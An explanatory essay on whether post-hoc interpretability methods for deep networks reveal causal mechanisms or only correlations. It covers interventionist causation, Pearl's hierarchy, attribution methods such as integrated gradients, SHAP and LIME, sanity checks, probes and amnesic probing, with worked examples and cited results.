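# Post-hoc explanation of deep networks: do the methods reveal mechanisms or only correlations?

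## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what would make it mechanistic?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a neural network that researchers obtain by analysing the network after training. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples. Their developers can describe the training in full, but usually cannot say how a trained network gets from a particular input to a particular output. Post-hoc methods try to explain this. Some score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Others read information out of the network's internal activity, divide the network into parts, or alter a part to see what happens. Researchers disagree about whether these methods reveal the mechanism that produces the behaviour or only patterns that correlate with it.

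### What is inside a network

The basic part of a deep network is the neuron, or unit. It multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. For example, if a neuron using that function has weights 3 and −1 and a constant of 0, inputs 2 and 5 give a sum of 1 and an activation of 1. Inputs 1 and 5 give a sum of −2, so the activation is 0.

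Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the input and each later layer takes the activations of the one before, so layer l computes a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where a⁽⁰⁾ is the input and the last layer's activations are the output. Neurons between the input and output are called "hidden" units. After training, the weights are fixed, while the activations change with each input. Researchers often treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, so a direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons.

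Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on text split into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Each layer reads the stream and adds the result of its computation back in, so later layers can use what earlier layers computed. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes how much weight to give each earlier position and brings over a transformed version of what is there. Blocks of ordinary neurons then process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

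Engineers choose a network's number of layers, kinds of part, training data and measure of error, but they do not choose its weights. The weights start out random, and a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all of them slightly in whatever direction lowers the error. Nothing in the procedure assigns a job to any neuron or head, but Rabiza (2026) observes in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that networks develop specialised roles that their designers often did not anticipate. An engineer can therefore look up every weight and activation and still lack an account of the network's functional organisation, meaning which learned parts do what and how they work together.

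Some models, such as a short list of rules or the points scores doctors use to estimate a patient's risk, need no post-hoc explanation because their workings are visible. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use such models instead of explanations of opaque ones. The search for mechanisms is part of post-hoc explanation, which starts from a network that nobody built to be readable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates post-hoc explanations for non-specialists, such as a loan applicant who wants to know why the bank said no, from those for theorists. Theorists have to work much as other scientists do, combining several kinds of experiment, testing hypotheses and revising their theories.

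### What counts as a mechanism

Philosophers of science based their accounts of mechanisms mostly on biology. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities arranged so that together they regularly bring about a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the things involved, and activities are what they do. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its electrical state. The arrangement matters as much as the parts, since the cells have to be close together and the steps have to happen in order.

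Two further points in that paper apply to networks. First, if a mechanism runs A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity that the scientist should be able to name, and the explanation is incomplete if nobody can name it. Second, Machamer and colleagues define functions as the roles that entities and activities play in a mechanism. The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood as a contribution to delivering oxygen and nutrients. On this view, a neuron has a function only as part of something larger.

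Rabiza applies the scheme to image classifiers. The entities are neurons, filters, layers and circuits, and the activities are the arithmetic operations they carry out. The mechanism starts when an image arrives and finishes with a probability for each label. This mapping works, but any program is a mechanism at the level of its arithmetic, and a complete printout of the multiplications would satisfy the definition without helping the reader understand the program. Rabiza acknowledges that looking at neurons one at a time doesn't show what they contribute to the network's overall behaviour. A useful explanation has to divide the network into larger or different parts, and Williams and colleagues doubt that there is only one correct way to do this.

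Later philosophers trimmed the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a widely adopted minimal version, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for it. The entry lists correlational patterns among the things that are not mechanisms. It also describes two ways a model can fall short. A phenomenal model gives the inputs and outputs of a system without its internal causal structure. A how-possibly model describes parts that could produce the behaviour, whether or not they do. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers correctly. It might carry digits as a schoolchild does, or look up the answer in a large stored table of sums. Either explanation would be a how-possibly model until someone showed that this network works that way.

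### Finding causes by intervening

"Responsible for" is a causal phrase, and the account of causation that best fits experiments on networks is interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward developed at length in 2003. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains the idea with a barometer. Air pressure affects both the barometer's reading and the chance of a storm, so the reading predicts the storm, but moving the needle by hand does not cause one. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(storm | reading) differs from P(storm), while P(storm | do(reading)) equals P(storm), where "do" marks a value that somebody set rather than observed.

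Changing X "in the right way" means meeting four conditions. The intervention must take complete control of X. It must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X, as a pill does if the act of giving it helps patients recover. It must not share a cause with Y that affects Y by another route, so an experimenter must not check the air pressure before deciding where to set a barometer's needle. And it must leave Y's other causes unchanged. A programmer who overwrites one activation in a running network with a fixed number can meet all four conditions more cleanly than almost any biologist, although the network might never produce that number by itself.

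In 2007 Carl Craver proposed that a component belongs to a mechanism if it lies inside the system, if some intervention on it changes the behaviour of the whole, and if some intervention on the behaviour of the whole changes the component. For a network, the first kind of experiment might be removing an attention head and finding that the model can no longer do a task. The second might be giving the model the task and finding that the head becomes active. Critics replied that nobody can intervene on the behaviour of the whole without directly altering its parts, so the second experiment doesn't test the effect of one thing on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mechanisms describes a repair that Craver and two colleagues proposed in 2021, which treats the paired experiments as evidence for a simpler fact, that the component lies on a causal path between the input and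 the output.

AI researchers use the word "mechanistic" much more loosely than this. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, find four meanings. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it discovers the causal mechanisms by which a network's internal representations lead from input to output. Only this sense bears on whether a method has found a mechanism or a correlation. In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's internals is mechanistic. In the narrow cultural sense, the word means work from one research community with roots in AI safety, and in the broad cultural sense it means all AI interpretability research. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, to distinguish the analysis of circuits from the then dominant methods of highlighting important pixels. A paper described as mechanistic may therefore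 contain no causal evidence, while some older work on language models provides such evidence but doesn't use the term.

Several researchers set an even stricter standard, calling an explanation mechanistic only if it describes a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads illustrate the difference. Given the text "ABABA", these attention heads find an earlier "A", attend to the token that came after it, and so help the model predict "B". This is a causal mechanism for part of the process. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the stricter standard would also require explaining how the model identifies the text as a repeating two-token pattern, and how it gets to its prediction after attending to the earlier tokens.

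### Two copies of one number

A small network shows why intervention matters. It takes a single number, x. Two hidden units copy it, so h₁ = x and h₂ = x. The output is y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which makes it depend only on h₁. When x = 3, both activations and the output are 3.

Across any varied set of inputs, both copies correlate perfectly with the output. A probe, which is a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations, would recover x from either unit without error. But setting h₂ to zero leaves the output at 3, while setting h₁ to zero reduces it to 0. Like the barometer, the second copy shares a cause with the outcome but has no effect on it. In Craver's terms, it passes one half of the test, because changing what the whole network is doing changes the second copy, but it fails the other half, because changing the second copy doesn't change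 what the network does.

Different output weights give other networks with the same behaviour:

| Output weights (first copy, second copy) | Output for x = 3 | Output with first copy set to 0 | Output with second copy set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 and 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| ½ and ½ | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Recordings of the input, both copies and the output are identical for all three networks, so recordings alone cannot distinguish them, but two interventions can. Reading the output weights would also work here. In a large model, however, a unit's influence runs through many layers and an enormous number of weights, and no single weight gives the answer.

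### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl generalised the point into a hierarchy of causal questions, often called the ladder of causation. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) describes three levels. The lowest is association, written P(y | x), which concerns how seeing one thing changes what we should expect of another. For example, sales records alone can establish that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The middle level is intervention, P(y | do(x)), which concerns what would happen if we acted, such as by doubling a shop's prices. Old sales records are not enough to predict this, because earlier price rises took place in other circumstances and for other reasons. The highest level is counterfactuals, which concern a particular case whose outcome has already occurred, such as whether the aspirin stopped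 my headache. Pearl writes these as P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome y′.

Answers at a higher level settle questions at lower levels, but not the other way round. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) states this precisely in its Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which says that for almost all causal models, data from one level leave the facts at higher levels undetermined. The three small networks above are an example, since all their associations are the same but the effects of interventions differ.

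The upper boundary, between interventions and counterfactuals, is more contested than the lower one. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that the meaning of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning, which blurs the distinction. Pearl replied that the levels differ strongly in a technical sense, even if his book did not make this evident. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023), which recounts the exchange, supports Maudlin's doubt on other grounds and proposes a hierarchy with a narrower middle level.

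In a neural network, experiments can also answer counterfactual questions. Pearl holds that experiments cannot do this because nobody can go back to a patient who took a drug and see how the same patient would have fared without it. But a researcher can run the same input through the same weights with one activation changed, and the result is what would have happened in that case. The weights amount to a complete causal model at the level of neurons, so any question about individual activations can in principle be answered. Bareinboim and colleagues make the general point that anyone who has the mechanisms can read off whatever causal information they want.

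The weights do not directly provide answers about the concepts people want to discuss, such as the subject of a sentence or the sentiment of a review, because no label marks certain activations as "the subject is plural". Most of the difficulty lies in working out where and how the network represents such a concept. An experiment on activations shows what role the subject's number plays only if the researcher has worked this out correctly.

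### When claims go further than the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use Pearl's hierarchy as a standard for interpretability research, and argue that papers in the field often draw conclusions at a higher level of the hierarchy than their evidence supports. They give the example of activation patching, in which a researcher replaces a part's activation on one input with its activation on another and measures the change in the output. If patching some set of parts changes the model's behaviour, the result shows that intervening on them is enough to change the output. It doesn't show that the behaviour depends on those parts, or that only they could produce it, yet papers tend to claim they have found "the mechanism". Steering can lead to a similar error. Adding a certain direction to the activations may make a model more polite, but this doesn't show whether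 the model relies on that direction when it is polite without the intervention.

In a pilot study of how common such mismatches are, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers. They graded each claim on the three-level scale, once for what the method could establish and once for how strongly the claim was worded. Of the 185 claims with usable grades, 53.5% were worded more strongly than their method could support. Most of these were one level too high, typically an intervention result reported as finding "the circuit". The rest, 12.4% of all the claims, were two levels too high, as when researchers train a probe and conclude that the model "encodes" something. The rate of overstatement was highest in papers on discovering circuits, averaging 64%, and lowest in applied papers, at 35%.

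These figures depend on how the claims were graded. A language model did the initial grading under human supervision, and seven models then graded the same claims with only moderate agreement (0.56 for the wording, where 1 is perfect). The grading rules put "encodes" and "represents" on the top level by definition, although many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that the information can be decoded. Hedges did not lower a grade. When the team reclassified twelve claims whose gap came only from conventional phrasing, the share dropped to 47%. The rules also oddly count a claim of uniqueness as counterfactual, although whether only one circuit fits the evidence is a question of identifiability, which can arise at any level of Pearl's hierarchy. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as a sign that the findings are untrustworthy. The result does show that the field's usual verbs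 do not distinguish association from causation, so a reader has to look at the experiment to learn which one a paper has found.

### Four different claims

The verbs cover at least four different claims. Take a language model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is".

One claim is that the model encodes the subject's number, meaning that someone with the activations could work out whether the subject is singular or plural. Recordings and a probe can support this claim, but it implies nothing about how the model chooses the verb. In the small network, both copies encode x.

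The claim that the model uses the information is stronger, because it implies that changing the activations that carry the information would change the verb. Only an intervention, or a calculation from the weights that amounts to one, can establish this. Of the two copies of x, only the first passes this test.

An explanation of how the model computes the verb goes further still, naming the parts involved and saying what each contributes and in what order. It would have to say how the model selected "keys" rather than the nearer noun "cabinet", what information it carried forward, and how later layers turned that information into a preference for "are". These steps are the arrows that Machamer and colleagues want filled in. If removing a part changes the verb, that shows the part matters but not what it does. An algorithm that gives the right verbs may still be only a how-possibly model.

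The most ambitious claim is about how the whole network works. It would explain nearly everything the model does and how the mechanisms for different behaviours fit together. Correct explanations of single behaviours might not add up to that, because the same heads and neurons can take part in many tasks. An account of what they do for verbs doesn't explain what they do when the model is translating a letter or writing code.

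## Can scores for the inputs show how a network works?

Attribution methods score each of a network's inputs by how much it contributed to a particular output. The inputs might be the pixels of an X-ray, the words of a review or the entries on a loan application. For images, researchers usually display the scores as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map.

### Four ways to assign credit

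The simplest method scores each input xᵢ by the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output f changes when xᵢ changes very slightly and the other inputs stay the same. This score can miss an input's effect when the network's output levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is the function that turns negative values into zero. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero even though raising it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

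Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. The scores for all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line.

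Shapley values come from game theory, which uses them to divide a payoff among players. The method starts with no inputs present, adds them one at a time, and credits each with the change in output when it arrives. Since the credit depends on the order, the method averages over all orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)]

The sum runs over the n! possible orders of n inputs, Pᵢ is the set of inputs that come before i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based the SHAP method on these values and proved that only one solution in a certain class has a set of desirable properties. But most networks can't run with an input missing, so the user has to choose a replacement for it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) found that different versions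 of the method give very different scores, and that some give nonzero scores to inputs the model never uses.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. For a piece of text, it deletes random sets of words, runs the network f on each altered version z, and fits a linear model g that predicts the network's output from the words that remain. The fit minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) gives more weight to versions closer to the original. The weights in g are the words' scores, and LIME limits how many words g can use to keep the result readable.

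LIME can expose faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to one that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. They found that the classifier relied on words from the message headers. One of these words, "Posting", appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism.

### One function, different scores

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give different scores for f = min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 2) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. Along that line x₁ is the smaller number, so it gets all the credit. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the inputs can be changed from their baseline values. Changing x₁ first leaves the output at min(1, 0) = 0, and changing x₂ then raises it to 1, so x₂ gets the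 credit. In the other order x₁ gets the credit, so on average each gets half.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in output if this input alone goes back to 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both methods' scores add up to the output of 1, and neither set contains a mistake. Integrated gradients gives x₂ a score of 0, which fits the fact that a slight change to x₂ would have no effect. But the output falls to 0 without x₂, and a user who saw only that score might conclude that x₂ isn't needed. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss almost the same example, say that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

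Disagreement is common in practice too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same order of importance). The survey traces many such problems to choices that users rarely see, including the baseline, the path from baseline to input, and what counts as an input being present. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs closely track one another, as a person's income and spending might, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful and stable ranking therefore has to leave some of them unordered.

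### Two mechanisms, one set of scores

Sundararajan and colleagues also require "implementation invariance", meaning that two networks with the same output for every input must receive the same scores. The rationale is that training might settle on either of two sets of weights for the same function, and credit for the output shouldn't depend on which. Integrated gradients meets this requirement because the gradient of a function doesn't depend on how a network computes it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SHAP meets it too, as does SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input.

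An explanation of the mechanism, however, has to account for the difference between those two sets of weights. One network might compute the minimum as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another as x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). At (1, 2), the hidden unit outputs 0 in the first network and 1 in the second. Fixing it at 0 leaves the first network's output at 1 but changes the second's from 1 to 2. Integrated gradients gives the same scores, (1, 0), for both networks.

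*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes a similar pair of systems, a stored table and a single rule, for modular addition, in which sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. Changing one stored answer need not affect the others, but changing the rule affects many answers together. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) proves that every recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, has a counterpart without feedback that produces the same outputs at any chosen delay. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay cannot distinguish the two, however many are run.

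Some methods violate implementation invariance. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass credit backwards through the layers by rules that depend on the network's structure, and Sundararajan and colleagues show that both can score two equivalent networks differently. Their scores are therefore sensitive to the mechanism, but one number per input doesn't describe it. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, acknowledge that they have not addressed interactions between inputs "or the logic employed by the network".

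### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

A map that can't distinguish two mechanisms might still accurately describe something about the function the network computes. To do so, it would at least have to change when what the network has learned is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. They replaced trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the examples, then compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

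Gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer to highlight broad regions of an image. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, gave almost the same maps however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Integrated gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost at once. The outline survives because the method multiplies gradients by the input image. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces very similar images.

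Two later papers qualify these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the multiplication by the input and found that every method that doesn't modify the gradients responded to randomisation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation also passed the test, which suggests that the test is too weak to rank methods.

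Researchers still use the test, and some methods still fail it. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, randomising the final classifier left SmoothGrad maps with a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as only a complementary diagnostic because of its known shortcomings. Even a clear pass shows only that the map depends on the learned function, because randomising the weights changes both the function and the mechanism.

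Another common check is whether the highlighted pixels fall on the object named in the label. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that larger models don't reliably score higher on this check. A low score is hard to interpret because the network may actually be using the background. Sundararajan and colleagues mention an image of a butterfly where the map also highlighted the leaf it was sitting on.

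### Choosing the map in advance

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can make an image produce almost any explanation map. They adjusted the image's pixels to bring its map close to a chosen target while penalising any change in the network's output. An altered picture of a dog, for example, looked the same and kept its classification, but its map closely resembled that of a cat picture. They tried this on 100 images for each of six methods, including integrated gradients. No classification changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. The attack also worked on three other network designs.

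At any input, the gradient is perpendicular to the surface of inputs that share the same output. In a ReLU network, that surface is made of flat pieces that meet at kinks, so a tiny step along it can change the gradient's direction sharply. Dombrowski and colleagues largely recovered the original explanation maps by replacing ReLU with a smoother function when computing them, but the resulting maps explain a slightly different network.

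A developer can also manipulate the explanations by retraining the model, according to *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020). Realistic images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Retraining can therefore leave the model's outputs on these images unchanged while giving its gradients almost any value in directions that lead away from them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) interprets the attack on images as a case of two very different explanations that fit the same behaviour equally well. That goes a little further than the experiment supports, because the original and altered images of the dog are different inputs. The network may process them differently, and the gradient may be correct for both. The experiment does show that the map is not a stable account of why the network chose "dog".

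### Scores that fail to predict behaviour

Users of attribution often have practical questions, such as whether raising an applicant's credit score would change a lender's decision. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that are both complete and linear can fail to answer them. This large family includes integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

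Suppose a model has a single input x, and its output is 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at the actual input, x = 1. Completeness then fixes the input's score at 1. But one such model's output might rise steadily from 0 to 1, while another's rises to 1.5 at x = 0.75 and is falling at x = 1. Increasing the input slightly from 1 would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

The theorem generalises this to many inputs. It assumes that the baseline puts some weight on values outside the range the user cares about, and that the models can vary freely outside that range, as ReLU networks can. Then for any two behaviours within the range, there are two models, one with each behaviour, that have the same score. Any rule that uses the score to distinguish the behaviours therefore does no better than random guessing. Its specificity is at most 1 − sensitivity, where sensitivity and specificity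 are its worst-case chances of being right about models of each kind.

This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that training produces such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. The image tests varied single pixels, however, so they are weaker evidence about the broad regions that people usually look at in a heat map.

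Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again instead. Suppose someone wants to know whether a model responds to any of the ten pixels of a watermark. If they know a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of real effects with no false alarms.

### Can an approximate explanation be trusted?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues more broadly against post-hoc explanation. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would equal the model, she argues, and nobody would need the original. Explanations therefore "must be wrong" somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases are wrong can't trust it.

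The first step of this argument does not follow, because an explanation can leave things out without being false. For example, "The output is never larger than x₁" is true of both minimum networks and shorter than a full description of either. Rudin's second argument is stronger. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race could imitate COMPAS closely even if COMPAS does not use race. LIME is less prone to this error because it deletes inputs at random, which breaks the correlations between them.

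She also objects that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, a picture of a dog produces nearly identical maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". She would call most such explanations "summaries of predictions".

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) replies that science often relies on simplifications that are strictly false. On this view, an approximate explanation can yield justified knowledge if researchers state its limits and test what it suggests. The paper's main case is a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Their best network relied on certain hormone-producing cells and nerve tissue, not on the insulin-producing beta cells that researchers usually emphasise. Klein's team followed up the maps by measuring the tissue, and found that the clusters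 of hormone-producing cells lay significantly closer to fat cells in diabetic patients.

This is a good defence of attribution as a source of hypotheses about diabetes, but it doesn't answer Rudin's complaint about the model. The finding about fat cells is based on measurements of tissue, and would hold even if the maps had misrepresented the network. Oh says he is more concerned with understanding the phenomenon than the model, and admits he has not turned his limits on approximation into measurable criteria.

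Attribution can still help explain the model itself when someone checks the scores by changing the input. In the atheism example, deleting "Posting" from a message and running the classifier again would show whether the word affects the prediction. But this test would not show the steps between the word and the prediction. Finding those steps requires looking at the activity inside the network.

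## If information can be read from a network's activity, does the network use it?

Researchers can read a network's activity without changing it, for example by training a probe to predict some property of the input or by finding the inputs that most excite a single unit. But a network can hold readable information that it doesn't use, as the small network with two copies of x showed.

### How probes work

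To build a probe, researchers run a trained network on many inputs and record the activations h at one layer. They label each input with the property of interest, such as a word's part of speech, and train a small model to predict the label from h. A linear probe computes

p(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Each possible label's score is a weighted sum of the activations h, with weights from that label's row of the matrix A, plus a constant from b. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training changes only A and b, not the network's weights. A nonlinear probe adds one or more layers of hidden units between h and the scores.

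Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but this wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. Information theory gives another reason for caution, because a network computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain more information about a property than the input did. A probe therefore measures how easily a certain kind of model can extract the property, which depends on the probe as well as the network.

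### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A powerful probe could learn to label parts of speech even if the network had computed little about them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this and applied it to a language model called ELMo. They gave each distinct word a random tag from the 45 standard part-of-speech tags, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb everywhere it appeared. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

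| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large nonlinear one can memorise nearly anything. Selectivity also complicated a comparison between ELMo's layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's lead may only mean that word identity is easier to read from it.

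The random tags are an imperfect control. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best possible model for the task would only memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74% on random tags even though other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. The activations may identify the word, which determines its random tag, so success on the control task doesn't always show that the probe itself learned much.

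Researchers still adapt such controls to new settings. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

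Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asks instead how well a simple model could predict the property from the surface of the input. This gives a floor, and the most that anyone could predict from the full input gives a ceiling. The useful figure is then how far the probe gets from one to the other:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to several well-known results. Probes on the language model Llama-2 can predict the coordinates of places around the world from their names, and they recover 63–77% of the range above a floor based on fragments of the spelling. Names of places within New York City often include boroughs and street numbers, so the floor there is 0.33, and the published scores of 0.22 and 0.36 are below or close to it. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status scored 0.94–0.98, but a model that saw only the words of the conversation scored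 0.92–0.98. Those conversations were written to reveal the attributes, so they can't show whether the probed model represents them.

Probes for whether a statement is true did better. Garg trained a text-only model on statements comparing numbers, and it scored at chance on statements about Spanish translations. The published probes reached 0.97 on the same transfer. This gap is good evidence that the network has computed something that isn't obvious from the wording.

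### Information the network has no need for

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks hold information that is useless for their task. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks on ordinary sentence pairs and others on the same number of pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense can't help with the task in the second set, since it never varies. They then probed both kinds of network for tense, using new sentences in the past and present.

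In one design, the probe for tense was 82.9% accurate on the network trained with mixed tenses and 82.8% accurate on the one trained only on the past tense. Chance was 50%. Results for whether the subject was singular or plural were similar. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which another system had learned from a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell to around 60%, which was still above chance and about the same whether or not tense could help with the network's task.

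They also built an artificial task in which a network had to say whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, which didn't affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks, which may have less room for irrelevant information. Probe accuracy therefore can't tell us whether the networks trained on mixed tenses used tense or ignored it.

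### Removing a property

Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses information by deleting it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied the method to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe with weights W to predict a property from the activations h, then projected the activations onto the directions that don't affect the probe's output. If P is that projection, WPh = 0 for every h, so the probe can no longer detect the property. Another probe might still find it along other directions, so they repeated the procedure until new probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction step. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

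Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. This is high because the words were visible to it.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
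| Types of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find phrase boundaries, but removing this information did no harm. Removing information about coarse parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removal.

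The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to delete this information, and removing 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage. When they repeated the experiment with the words hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.7% after either kind of removal. Removing phrase boundaries in that version lowered accuracy only slightly, by up to 1.5 percentage points.

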